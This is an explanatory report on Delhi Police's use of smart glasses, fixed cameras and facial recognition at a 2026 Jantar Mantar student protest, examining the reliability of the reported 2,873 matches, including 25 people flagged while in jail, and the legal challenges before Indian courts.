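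Pahwa goes further, writing that there is little doubt police were recording videos to run facial recognition on the students. This is a reasonable description of the whole operation, since police said they were checking footage from other cameras against criminal databases. But it is still an inference that Lamba used his glasses for this purpose. Even if he recorded a video, someone would have had to copy it to a police system before officers could search it for faces.

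Brut noted during the sit-in that police had not publicly explained how officers were using the Meta glasses. The explanations police have given concern other equipment or filming in general. Police sources told Mehrotra about the four fixed units at the entrances and exits. *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers told the Delhi High Court that "every protest is videographed". In August, according to Roy, police told the Supreme Court that they had used facial recognition only to find people with criminal records.

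### Why an officer's own glasses are a problem

A recording made on duty may become evidence for or against a protester, or against the officer. If the officer made it with personal glasses, it goes to a personal phone before it reaches any police system. The officer can then trim, delete or share it without leaving a police record. Rahim similarly complains that officers filmed protesters on their own phones, which he says puts the footage outside any official control.

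This matters for the clashes of 20 July because police and the CJP each have an interest in showing only some of what happened. If Lamba was recording during the march, his glasses may have captured the moments before and after the slap. The footage might support any explanation he gives, or it might strengthen the case against him. An investigator would need the complete file, but if the glasses were his own, Lamba would have had the first chance to keep or delete it.

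Indian courts accept digital recordings from private devices. Under the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that took effect in July 2024, a party who submits an electronic record needs a certificate that identifies it and includes a hash value, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. But a hash can only reveal changes made after someone calculates it. If an officer keeps a clip for three weeks before handing it over, and the hash is calculated only then, it cannot show whether anyone altered the clip during those weeks.

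Police therefore need an audit log, a record of who opened, copied or deleted a file and when. Facial-recognition glasses also need a log of matches, showing the score, the stored photograph and what the officer did next. Without one, someone stopped after a false match would struggle to prove that the glasses were the reason. Police have not said publicly whether the AjnaLens phones keep such a log. Rahim wants the court to order police to disclose the threshold and what they did after each match, and to order the manufacturer to disclose what data it holds.

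Consumer glasses can also send images to foreign servers. Any picture an officer took for the assistant on Meta glasses would have gone to Meta, but a sighting of the glasses does not prove that Meta received images of protesters' faces. Many phones also back up their photo galleries automatically to Apple or Google. Delhi Police could not delete those copies on their own authority, and might not know that they existed.

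The AjnaLens glasses avoid some of this if they really work offline, as police say. Their main risk is that the people they scan may be questioned because of a false match. With consumer glasses, the concern is more that footage of a protester may end up somewhere neither the protester nor the police can trace.

### How body cameras compare

Police forces introduced body cameras partly to deal with these problems. The force owns the camera, knows which officer is wearing it, and can collect the footage at the end of a shift. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, uploads recordings to a secure system and normally deletes them after 31 days unless it needs them as evidence. Officers can still forget to switch a camera on, or choose not to, but a supervisor can check whether the expected recording exists.

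Delhi Police issued body cameras to officers at Jantar Mantar in October, during protests there over a revision of the electoral rolls. Senior officers were to wear them too. Three women journalists had recently accused police of sexual harassment and misconduct at another protest there. Police sources said the recordings would help investigate complaints against officers and settle disputes about what had happened, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

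Those aims require rules about storage as well as cameras. During the July sit-in, a senior officer told The Indian Express that police had no fixed guidelines on how long to keep recordings and might keep whatever future investigations needed. Even without such guidelines, a body camera gives a better chain of custody than an officer's own glasses, but protesters don't know when police will delete the footage.

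India already has a system for handling some of the video that officers record on their phones. Its criminal procedure code requires police to record searches and seizures, preferably on a mobile phone, and the government's eSakshya app lets them upload the recordings to official storage with the time and location attached. Police could require a similar upload for any wearable camera. Banning personal recording glasses on duty would be simpler, since officers who need to film a protest can use a body camera.

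### An American parallel

The American news site 404 Media reported a similar sighting in July 2025. Photographs and videos showed a US Customs and Border Protection agent wearing Meta glasses at an immigration raid outside a Los Angeles shop on 30 June. The site could not establish whether the agent had recorded anything, which is also the main uncertainty about Lamba.

The American agency did give an explanation. It said that it had no arrangement with Meta and did not authorise agents to use personal recording devices, but that Border Patrol agents could wear sunglasses they had bought themselves. Under that policy, the glasses were not official equipment and filming with them would break the rules. But agents could still wear a camera as long as they did not use it, which neither a bystander nor a supervisor can easily check. A ban on wearing such glasses on duty would be easier to enforce,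 because a supervisor who knows the model can recognise it whether or not the camera is on.

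## How reliable was the facial recognition used at Jantar Mantar?

Delhi Police have not published an error rate for the facial recognition they used at the CJP protest, so outsiders cannot say exactly how reliable it was. Police told the Supreme Court that it had identified 2,873 people with criminal records. A newspaper checked 205 of them and found that at least 25 were in jail when the system placed them at the protest. The check does not show how many of the other identifications were wrong.

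### The cameras

The four fixed facial-recognition units stood at the entry and exit points of the sit-in. Police put them there after the clashes of 20 July, according to The Week. They were linked directly to the police database and officers monitored them in real time, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026). The police's facial-recognition glasses instead search a copy of the records on a phone. An entrance is a fairly good place to match faces, because people slow down there and mostly look in the same direction.

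Police also parked camera vehicles at the site. The best documented is Ikshana, a surveillance van that the camera company CP PLUS and Delhi Police developed as a prototype before the 2023 G20 summit. It has eight high-definition cameras on a telescopic mast. Computers inside the van run live facial recognition, read number plates and analyse crowd density, according to BOOM. Pahwa describes the software drawing green boxes around faces on the video. These boxes mark faces the software has detected, whereas a green box in the AjnaLens glasses means the software found no match.

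Accounts differ about the second vehicle. BOOM identifies it as DP-Drishti, which police had launched in Shahdara district, in the east of the city. The Tribune says its cameras can scan several faces a minute, which would cover only a small part of a large crowd. Daily Observer's *Delhi police uses facial recognition cameras near Jantar Mantar protest site* (2026), citing The Indian Express, instead lists Ikshana and a Mobile Command and Control Vehicle. Police may have brought all three.

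No report attributes any of the published matches to smart glasses. Early reports credit CCTV footage, and accounts of the police affidavit, a sworn statement to the Supreme Court, credit the system at the site as a whole. *Saving faces*, an article on Civilsdaily, a coaching site for civil service candidates, says police told the court they had also used smart spectacles. If correct, this would strengthen the case that officers used the AjnaLens glasses in July. However, other accounts of the affidavit do not mention spectacles, and A. A. Rahim's lawyer had raised them in the same proceedings, so the article may have confused the two sides. It also does not say how many matches the spectacles produced.

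### How police reached 2,873

During the sit-in, a police source told the news agency PTI that the system had identified over 2,500 people with criminal antecedents. By 27 July, the figure was 2,873. Hindustan Times' *101 murder accused among 989 identified in CJP protest* (2026) said that 989 of them had criminal antecedents, but according to NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters*, all 2,873 had criminal backgrounds and 989 had serious records.

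The affidavit, which the court considered on 18 August, supports NDTV's version. Police counted all 2,873 as people with records. The 989 are those whose alleged offence has its own heading in the police's list, which the Hindi news site Patrika published:

| Alleged offence | People |
|---|---|
| Murder | 101 |
| Attempted murder | 62 |
| Robbery, including gang robbery | 284 |
| Rape | 61 |
| Sexual offences against children (POCSO Act) | 6 |
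| Molestation of women | 25 |
| Weapons offences | 229 |
| Snatching | 135 |
| Kidnapping | 19 |
| Drug offences | 67 |
| Other offences | 1,884 |
| Total | 2,873 |

Almost two-thirds of the people are in the last category, "other", which covers all remaining offences under the criminal codes and special laws. Police told the court that their records cover only people accused of serious offences, not minor ones such as traffic violations, but readers can't check this from the "other" category. The affidavit also doesn't specify whether the people were convicts, accused or merely named in a case, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*.

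Police also divided the matches by source, with 2,402 from Crime Kundli, the force's own biometric database, and 471 from dossiers, which are police files on individuals. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* also reports that 92 people were each linked to more than ten cases and that police classified 47 as history-sheeters.

In July, police sources said the system was meant to find wanted people, absconders and history-sheeters. The 47 history-sheeters make up less than 2% of the matches, and published accounts of the affidavit include no figure for wanted people or absconders. Most of the list may therefore be people with some police record whom the police were not looking for. Even a correct match does not mean the person did anything wrong at the protest.

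Another problem is that the count probably combines live alerts with later searches of recordings. It covers 20 to 26 July, but The Week's account suggests that the fixed units were not there for the march on 20 July, and NDTV reports that police searched CCTV footage from 20 to 22 July. An officer who receives a live alert can stop the person and check their identity, but by the time police search old footage, the person has already left.

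It is also unclear whether police counted people in the crowd or names in the database. One face can resemble several stored photographs, so if police counted every matching name, the 2,873 matches could have come from fewer protesters.

### The people who were in jail

In early September 2026, The Indian Express compared part of the list with police, jail and court records. It checked 205 people, focusing on the most serious accusations, and included everyone listed for murder, rape or sexual offences against children, and 37 of the 62 listed for attempted murder. At least 25 of the 205 were in Delhi's Tihar, Mandoli or Rohini prison complexes when the system flagged them. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) also reports this figure.

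| Alleged offence | People checked | In jail when flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 101 | 17 | 17% |
| Rape and sexual offences against children | 67 | 4 | 6% |
| Attempted murder | 37 | 4 | 11% |
| Total | 205 | 25 | 12% |

One of the 25 had been in jail since July 2023, three years before the protest. Another was an alleged gang gunman whom police had arrested after a shootout, in connection with the well-known killing of a gym owner in south Delhi. He was also in prison, so if police had believed he was at Jantar Mantar, they would have had to investigate an escape.

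The system flagged three of the 25 on 24 July, 21 on 25 July and one on 26 July, the day after the CJP called off the sit-in. Police sources had begun describing the fixed units before 24 July. Without daily totals for the whole list, there is no way to tell whether the system had a higher error rate on 25 July or flagged more people that day.

Police say they do not act on a match alone. Officers first carry out "field verification", confirming who the person is and whether they were at the site. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reports that a special investigation team would examine only people with records of serious offences. According to Civilsdaily, verification of the list was still pending in September.

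This policy could prevent wrongful arrests, but it does not make the figure of 2,873 reliable. Before police had finished checking the identifications, they told the Supreme Court that the system had identified that many people. They could have found these 25 errors beforehand by comparing the list with prison registers.

Field verification will also be harder for people who were not in prison in July. Someone who spent 25 July alone at home may struggle to prove it weeks later, while a prisoner can easily show where they were. Civilsdaily notes that police have set no standard of proof or deadline for the checks.

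A British case shows that officers can fail to catch a false match. Thames Valley Police matched Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, with footage of a burglar in a city Choudhury had never visited. The man in the footage looked noticeably younger and resembled Choudhury only in his curly hair. Police still handcuffed Choudhury and held him for nearly ten hours, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

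### What 25 out of 205 shows

The 12% is a minimum for this sample, because the newspaper could rule someone out only if that person was in custody. If the system wrongly flagged a man who was at work across Delhi, the jail records would not show the mistake.

The real share of errors could be much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a false match is equally likely to land on anyone on file, whether in jail or free. If half the people on file for these offences were in jail, the 25 visible errors, which are matches to people in jail, would imply about 50 errors in total, or a quarter of the sample. If only 12% were in jail, we would expect about 25 visible errors even if the software had picked all 205 names at random. Police have the records to calculate that share, but no published figure shows which case is closer to the truth.

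For the same reason, the 12% doesn't apply to the whole list of 2,873 names, where it would mean about 350 people. Suspects in murder and rape cases are more likely to be in jail than people accused of snatching or minor assault, so errors are easier to detect among the 205. The same check on the other 2,668 names might show a smaller share in jail even if the software was wrong just as often. The only firm minimum for the whole list is the 25 known cases, or just under 1%.

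The newspaper's check could also contain mistakes. Press reports identify several of the 25 by a single common name, so the newspaper could conceivably have confused one of them with a namesake in jail. This is less likely because the newspaper used three kinds of records and the press reports give details of arrests and charges.

### Wrong face or wrong name?

False matches are the most obvious explanation for the 25 errors, but wrongly labelled photographs could also cause them. For example, police might arrest two men together and attach each man's photograph to the other's record. If one went to prison and the other later went to Jantar Mantar, the software would correctly match the second man's face with his own photograph, but the record would give the name of the man in prison. The same thing can happen if a suspect gives police somebody else's name.

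Civilsdaily argues that these errors point to faults in the database and the matching rather than to borderline images. The jail records can't confirm this because they show only that the name was wrong. To find the cause, police would have to compare the face at the protest with the photograph on file and a recent photograph of the prisoner. If the first two show the same man and the third shows someone else, the photograph on file has the wrong name, but if the first two show different men, the software made a false match.

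Any large police archive is likely to contain some photographs labelled with the wrong name. Software that compares a crowd with hundreds of thousands of photographs should also be expected to produce some false matches. Police could reduce false matches by raising the similarity threshold, but this would not correct the labelling errors.

### Why the size of the database matters

Published figures for the Delhi Police database range from about 20,000 to 350,000 people. *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* (Niyogi, 2025) gives the largest figure, for known criminals in the database at the police's central command centre. Kava and Karunakaran list several others. The figures may describe different databases, and police have not made clear how many photographs the cameras at Jantar Mantar searched.

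The number of photographs the software compares a face with could greatly affect the chance of a false match. At the illustrative rate of one false match in a million comparisons, a face compared with 350,000 photographs has about a 70% chance of producing no false matches (0.999999 multiplied by itself 350,000 times), and so about a 30% chance of producing at least one. With 10,000 photographs, the chance of at least one is about 1%.

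The table applies the same assumption to a crowd of 10,000 people, none of whom is on file:

| Photographs searched | Where the number comes from | Chance of a false match per person | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | BOOM's minimum for the glasses | 1% | 100 |
| 20,000 | Police official, 2025 | 2% | 200 |
| 65,000 | Police figure for the glasses | 6% | 630 |
| 150,000 | Database of history-sheeters, 2019 | 14% | 1,400 |
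| 350,000 | Command centre database, 2025 | 30% | 3,000 |

In the last row, the software would produce about 3,500 false matches but flag only 3,000 people, because some would be matched more than once. That is close to the police's figure of 2,873 only by coincidence, since the error rate and the size of the crowd are both invented. The example shows that a system can produce a list of that length from a crowd with no criminals in it, but not that the police's matches were false.

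The actual error rate could be higher or lower than one in a million. People who camped at the site for days may have passed the cameras many times, and each pass was another chance for an error. But police could have set a stricter threshold for a large database.

If the aim was to find wanted people and absconders, police could also have loaded only those people's photographs. This would have reduced false matches and spared officers from verifying thousands of people whom nobody was seeking.

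### Why an 80% threshold is not 80% accuracy

The 80% threshold that Delhi Police disclosed in 2022 measures how similar two photographs are, not the chance that a match is correct. The Indian Express (2022) and other outlets wrongly called it an accuracy rate. National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* correctly explains that it measures similarity, but wrongly says that it leaves a 20% margin of error.

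Accuracy has to come from a test with people whose identities are already known. Even then, the share of correct matches depends on who is in the crowd. Suppose a system finds 90% of the people who are on file and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and police use it on 10,000 people:

- If 50 of them are on file, the system correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags about 100. Fewer than a third of its matches are right.
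- If 1,000 of them are on file, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 90. More than nine in ten matches are right.

At a protest where few people have police records, most matches could be wrong even if the same software, set to the same threshold, performs well in a test.

Police officers can misunderstand the score too. One told Niyogi that the software gives "a percentage score indicating the likelihood of a match". An officer who believes this could read a score of 85% as an 85% chance of having found a murder suspect.

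The 80% threshold may not have applied in July, because police have used other software since they disclosed it. In 2025, vans in two districts ran an Israeli program, according to Security Today's *Police to soon deploy facial recognition tech across Delhi*. Even under the earlier policy, officers could pursue a match below 80% if they had other evidence.

### What tests of other systems show

Facial recognition can work very well with good photographs. In tests published in 2018 by NIST, the US standards institute, the best algorithms failed in only 0.2% of searches through a database of 26.6 million photographs, most of them portraits of people facing the camera.

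Facial recognition is harder in crowds. In 2017 NIST published a test on video of people who were not posing. At an airport boarding gate, the best algorithm identified about 94% of people. In a sports venue, the leading algorithm identified between 36% and 87%, depending on where the camera was. Software has improved a great deal since then, but the position of the camera still matters. Delhi's units at the entrances probably got clearer pictures than the cameras on Ikshana's mast, which filmed people from above. The face coverings that many students wore would have made matching harder for both.

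Error rates also vary between groups of people. In 2019, NIST reported on 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. False match rates were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs affect error rates.

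A more recent British test is closer to Delhi's situation. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search their national photograph database, and the government published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the software produced false matches for 4% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people. This difference is unfair to a minority in Britain, and in Delhi, software with the same weakness would produce more false matches for almost the entire crowd. Software trained and tested on Indian faces might avoid the problem, but Delhi Police have published no such test.

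Other police forces publish more data. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and set off 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. Delhi Police could publish the same three numbers for Jantar Mantar. The London figures are the force's own, and its cameras check faces against much shorter lists than Delhi's largest database. Still, ten false alerts in about 2,000 is far better than at least 25 in 205, even allowing for how the newspaper chose its sample.

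### Delhi's record since 2018

Delhi Police first acquired facial recognition to trace missing children, after a High Court direction in 2018, but soon began using it for a very different purpose. In 2018, they told the court that the software was only 2% accurate, which they called "not good", according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. Children's faces change quickly, so this result is weak evidence of how well the software would have recognised adults.

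In December 2019, during protests against a new citizenship law, police used facial recognition to pick out "habitual protestors" and to screen the crowd at a rally for the prime minister. Marda (2020), in *View*, criticised this expansion in the use of facial recognition. An investigation by The Indian Express in the same year found three sets of photographs. The first showed more than 150,000 history-sheeters, and the second showed 2,000 terror suspects. Police had compiled the third from protest footage and described the people in it as "rabble-rousers and miscreants", so someone could end up on file merely by attending a protest. Police now say their system keeps no profiles of peaceful protesters without criminal records.

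After the Delhi riots of 2020, police used facial recognition to find suspects. In one murder case, the investigating officer said that software had identified all 29 accused. Niyogi reports that courts granted bail to 27 of them and discharged one. Judges grant bail for many reasons, so it does not show that the software was wrong. However, according to Kava and Karunakaran, The Wire found that police had used only facial recognition to identify some of the people accused of rioting.

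Police had already tried facial recognition at Jantar Mantar in 2021, after people at a rally there allegedly shouted anti-Muslim slogans. Officers told The Hindu that their software could at best slightly narrow a list of suspects. They were searching a few videos after the event, whereas police in 2026 used live systems.

By 2025, police were much more confident. Officers told Niyogi that newer software could recognise blurred or partly covered faces and search a million records in a fifth of a second. Police in North West Delhi credited the system with at least 200 arrests since April 2024. These figures show that it can help find suspects, but police did not say how many innocent people it had flagged.

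In the same pilot project, a minibus with four roof cameras patrolled high-crime areas and identified 407 people with criminal histories between January and mid-August 2025. At Jantar Mantar, police reported seven times as many in a single week. The size of the crowd and the number of cameras may explain much of the increase, but so could a larger database or a lower threshold for a match.

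## Was the police surveillance lawful, and what have the courts done?

No Indian court has yet ruled on whether the surveillance of the CJP protest was lawful. Police were probably entitled to film the crowd, though not in every way that protesters describe. The facial recognition is harder to defend because no Act of Parliament clearly authorises it. On 1 September the Supreme Court closed the criminal cases against protesters, but let police open a new one against the 2,873 people they had flagged. It left the challenge to facial recognition for later.

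### The order of 9 June 2022

The most specific authority for the facial recognition is a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022. The Ministry of Home Affairs, which controls the force, cited the order in 2025 when answering a question from the MP Saket Gokhale. According to Niyogi, the ministry said the system would track "suspected individuals or known criminals" in line with the order.

Police had described narrower limits in July 2022, about six weeks after the order. According to Rahim's petition, they said in reply to a right-to-information request that they generally used facial recognition only to search for missing people, investigate heinous cases and identify dead bodies. The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026) omits heinous cases from its summary, which makes the limits sound stricter than they were.

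The text of the order does not appear to be public, so it is unclear which description is more accurate. Under the ministry's wording, police could search a crowd for anyone with a criminal record. They would need a case involving a heinous crime under the 2022 reply, and almost two-thirds of the people flagged in July were on file for "other" offences.

Even the broader version may not be enough, because a police order is not a law. In *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down night-time police visits to a suspect's home because they rested on departmental instructions with no basis in statute. Carnegie Endowment (2020) made a similar objection to the national facial recognition system, for which the home ministry had relied on a 2009 Cabinet note.

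### The Identification Act

The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 lets police take "measurements", which include photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. It covers people who are arrested, convicted, held in preventive detention, or ordered by a magistrate to give security for good behaviour. A magistrate can also order anyone to provide measurements for an investigation.

This gives police a basis for many of the photographs in their database, but not for measuring the faces of people who walk into a protest. Rahim argues that the Act therefore cannot authorise the scanning. Police could reply that the Act lets the authorities process criminal records to prevent crime, and that comparing those records with a video counts as processing. But the comparison also requires a new measurement of each face in the video, and the Act has no provision for taking one from a passer-by. The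 Act is also being challenged in the Supreme Court, in *Harshit Goel v. Union of India* and a second case.

The Act applies more directly to another of Rahim's allegations, that police checked protesters' fingerprints at random with Abhigyan, a mobile app that searches a national fingerprint database. If officers did this without an arrest, a magistrate's order or genuine consent, they had no power under the Act to demand the prints.

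### The DPDP Act's exemptions for the state

Critics often describe the DPDP Act as a law that would protect protesters if it did not exempt the police. SFLC.in's *Statement on Mass Surveillance During Protests* says that section 17(1) frees the state from consent requirements and from its other duties towards citizens. The Act in fact contains two separate exemptions:

- Section 17(1) covers processing to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, whoever does it. It removes the need for consent and most individual rights, but whoever controls the data must still keep it secure and answer for its contractors.
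- Section 17(2) lets the central government exempt a state body from the whole Act, on grounds such as national security or public order.

These exemptions, like the duties they apply to, do not start until May 2027, so in July 2026 the Act neither prohibited nor authorised the surveillance. Even once in force, an exemption from a data protection law would not give police a power to collect data.

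This timing is also a problem for part of Rahim's case. *Supreme Court To Hear MP AA Rahim's Plea Against Facial Recognition* (Mehta, 2026) reports that his lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, told the court that two private companies were holding protesters' data in violation of the DPDP Act. The companies can answer that the relevant duties had not yet begun. An older provision, section 43A of the Information Technology Act, still requires companies to pay compensation if their negligent security of sensitive data, including biometric data, causes someone a loss. It would help a protester after a leak, but not against the scanning itself.

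### Was ordinary filming lawful?

Police do not need a special statute for everything they do in public. They have a general duty to prevent and investigate crime, and the Supreme Court has accepted that video can help. In a 2009 case about damage to public property, it adopted a committee's recommendation that police be able to arrange to have people filmed while causing such damage.

The Solicitor General, one of the central government's most senior lawyers, told the Delhi High Court that police always record protests at Jantar Mantar, according to LiveLaw. He said they did so for law and order and that there was "no snooping". He also pointed to the hundreds of people making their own videos there. At a later hearing, he said the CJP had told its supporters to film everything, Bar and Bench reported. According to IANS (2026), the government's position is that nobody can reasonably expect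 privacy at a public protest.

This is a good argument about being seen, since people who march behind a banner want others to look at them, and many want to be on camera. It is weaker about what the state may do with the pictures, because the police, unlike a student filming a friend, can search a police database and arrest people.

Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the students' union at Jawaharlal Nehru University, alleges in a petition to the Delhi High Court that officers filmed protesters eating, resting and seeking medical help, and kept filming women after heavy rain had soaked their clothes. A wide shot of a crowd pushing at a barricade can help establish who attacked whom, but close-ups of a woman in wet clothes have no obvious policing purpose.

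Ghosh also alleges that officers threatened to send students' pictures to their parents and colleges. Such threats would be an abuse of power even if the recording was lawful. No court has tested these allegations.

### Does the facial recognition pass the Puttaswamy test?

The police case is weakest on whether any law authorises the surveillance. The Supreme Court has accepted some surveillance without a detailed statute, and police could cite *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981), which allowed them to watch habitual offenders under rules made for the purpose. But the court required reasonable grounds for watching someone and did not allow surveillance so intrusive that it curtailed a person's freedom. Rahim argues that scanning a whole crowd turns this narrow exception into the normal condition of attending a protest. Police classified only 47 of the 2,873 people flagged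 in July as history-sheeters, the group to which *Malak Singh* most clearly applies.

The standing orders on protests do not provide a legal basis for the scanning either. According to Rahim, who attaches them to his petition, they cover permission, conduct and dispersal, but not biometric data. A judge who applies *Puttaswamy* as written would probably find the scanning unlawful on that ground alone.

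**Is the aim legitimate?** Police have a stronger case here. *Puttaswamy* recognises preventing crime as a legitimate aim, and police installed the four entrance units after serious clashes. They say they wanted to find criminals who had infiltrated the protest.

However, a criminal record does not take away a person's right to protest. Police plainly have a legitimate reason to look for someone wanted for murder, but it is less clear what they gain by identifying someone who served a sentence for theft ten years ago and is now protesting peacefully. Critics point out that police first acquired the technology to trace missing children.

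**Were the means proportionate?** Rahim argues that police could have protected the site with barricades, checks at the entrances, ordinary cameras and the Rapid Action Force, a riot-control unit already there. These measures can stop someone carrying a weapon but cannot pick out a wanted person from a crowd of thousands, so they are only a partial substitute.

A short list of people with outstanding warrants would have been better, and police have not publicly explained why they needed a larger database.

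Kava and Karunakaran report that, according to the IFF, replies to right-to-information requests show that Delhi Police carried out no privacy assessment before introducing facial recognition. The IFF says there was none for the city's wider camera network either. An assessment would not have made the scanning lawful, but police could have used it to show they had considered a shorter list, a stricter threshold or a deletion date.

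SFLC.in wants the government to halt surveillance technologies that disproportionately affect privacy and free expression. It says any surveillance project must be necessary and use the least restrictive means.

### "Only people with criminal records"

In August police told the Supreme Court in an affidavit that their facial recognition was not indiscriminate. They said the software "does not automatically capture profile of every individual present" and picks out only people with records of serious offences, according to Jain's account in *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*.

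This describes the system's output, but the software still has to measure every face that the camera captures clearly, including those of children, journalists and passers-by. The affidavit can be accurate if "profile" means a lasting file with a name on it, but it would be wrong if it meant that the software does not measure everyone else's face.

Whether such a brief measurement intrudes on privacy is an open question in India. British judges answered it in *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed police cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. The system almost immediately deleted the measurements of people who did not match, but the High Court held in 2019 that taking them still interfered with those people's privacy. Rahim makes the same argument in very similar words.

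The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the Welsh deployments were unlawful because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. It also found fault with the force's data protection assessment, but it did not consider the intrusion on Bridges disproportionate. Delhi Police might win a similar argument with clear rules, a short list and immediate deletion, but they have published none of these safeguards.

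The affidavit's assurance also covers only the software. At a hearing on 3 August, a lawyer complained that the government had identified protesters through facial recognition without their consent. The Solicitor General replied that police had also used social media "and other things", according to LiveLaw (2026). The software could therefore fail to match a protester with no criminal record, and that person could still end up on a police list.

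### What about keeping the recordings?

Police need a separate justification for storing footage, because a recording that was lawful when it was made can become harder to defend over time. They have good reason to keep a clip of someone throwing a stone until the investigation and any trial are over, but much less reason to keep a month of footage of people talking and sleeping. Yet they had no fixed guidelines on when to delete such footage.

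Stored video also weakens the assurance about people without records. Even if the software immediately discards these people's measurements, police can later run the same footage through it again with a different database. Rahim wants the court to bar police from doing this and from using the recordings to compile a list of protesters.

Rahim also objects that there were no signs about the cameras. In *Paramvir Singh Saini v. Baljit Singh* (2020), the Supreme Court required police stations and investigators' offices to display notices that CCTV was in use. That ruling does not cover streets, so he can only argue from it by analogy. Still, notices at the four entrances would have cost little, and they would hardly have helped a wanted person, since the cameras were already visible.

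The table gives the likely answer for each activity. It is an assessment of the arguments, since no court has decided them.

| Activity | Is there a law? | Is the aim legitimate? | Is it proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly filming the crowd | General police duties are probably enough | Yes | Usually, but not for close-ups of people resting or in wet clothes |
| Live facial recognition | Probably not | Yes for wanted people, doubtful for everyone with a record | Doubtful with a large database and no published safeguards |
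| Keeping footage of an offence | Yes, as evidence | Yes | Yes, until the case ends |
| Keeping everyone else's footage | No clear law | Weak | Probably not without a deletion date |

### How the European Union limits the same technology

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in listed cases. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and this prohibition began to apply in February 2025, which is the date Kava and Karunakaran give for the Act itself.

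Police may use live facial recognition only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect or convict in a case involving a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

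The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed their own law allowing them. Police there need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on people's rights and may look only for specific individuals.

The third exception could have covered Delhi Police if they had been looking for a named murder suspect whom they had reason to expect at Jantar Mantar, but not if they were searching for everyone with a police record. The EU has separate and somewhat looser rules for searching recorded footage afterwards, but these also require a link to a particular offence, investigation or missing person. A search for the people who attacked officers on 20 July might meet that condition.

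### Aishe Ghosh's case in the Delhi High Court

Ghosh filed her petition during the sit-in. She asked the High Court to declare the continuous surveillance unconstitutional, and specifically challenged a permanent surveillance tower and the blanket use of videographers. In the meantime, she wanted all mass filming to stop unless the authorities could show a real and imminent threat to public order.

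The Solicitor General opposed the case on 20 July, the day of the march to Parliament, and called it "luxury litigation". The judges asked whether police had a standard operating procedure for protests and hunger strikes. The case returned on 24 July, but the lawyers did not finish their arguments, according to the Delhi High Court's order in *Aishe Ghosh versus Union of India* (2026).

By the next hearing, on 27 July, the protest had ended. The government argued that the petition no longer served any purpose, according to ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC*. Ghosh's lawyer, Nandita Rao, replied that she still wanted the court to declare the surveillance illegal. The judges told her to "let things cool down further" and to file a better petition asking for guidelines, LiveLaw reports. The next day they repeated the suggestion and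 said a new petition should follow a study of police procedures and the DPDP Act, according to LiveLaw's *Jantar Mantar Protests* (2026).

The court's suggestion has some merit, because a general case could produce rules for every protest in Delhi, while Ghosh's concerned one sit-in. But the dispute continued after the protest ended, because police still had the footage. A petitioner also cannot easily study procedures that police have not published, and the judges could have ordered police to produce them. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling on the merits and no new petition by Ghosh.

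### A. A. Rahim's case in the Supreme Court

Rahim, a Communist Party of India (Marxist) member of the upper house, filed a broader petition on 28 July. It names the government, the police, CP PLUS, which supplied the Ikshana van, and Dimension NXG, which makes the AjnaLens glasses. The petition repeats several of Ghosh's allegations, including those about wet clothes and threats to contact parents. The two cases share at least two lawyers, so the repetition does not independently confirm the allegations.

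His main request is for the court to stop facial recognition at peaceful protests until Parliament passes a law that allows it. If the judges refuse, he wants police to carry out a data protection assessment before every use. He also asks for:

- publication of the databases, similarity threshold, procedures and contracts
- a way for anyone who was at the protest to find out what data police hold on them and have it deleted
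- an order for the companies to preserve protesters' data during the case, delete it afterwards, and not use it to train their products

The court agreed on 13 August to hear the petition and grouped it with other cases about the protests. The petition makes a weaker claim than Guruswamy did about whether the companies hold protesters' data. It says that CP PLUS maintains Ikshana and that nobody has disclosed a data-handling agreement, which creates "a real risk" of access. According to police, the AjnaLens glasses work offline, so it is far from certain that Dimension NXG received any facial data. An order to disclose the contracts and storage arrangements would settle whether the companies hold the data.

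### The Supreme Court's order of 1 September

The criminal cases concluded before the privacy case. Police in several states had registered first information reports (FIRs), which formally open criminal investigations, over the July protests. On 28 July the Supreme Court protected protesters from coercive police action but excluded people with criminal antecedents. It clarified on 3 August that this exclusion did not cover minor offences or past participation in protests, according to The Week (2026).

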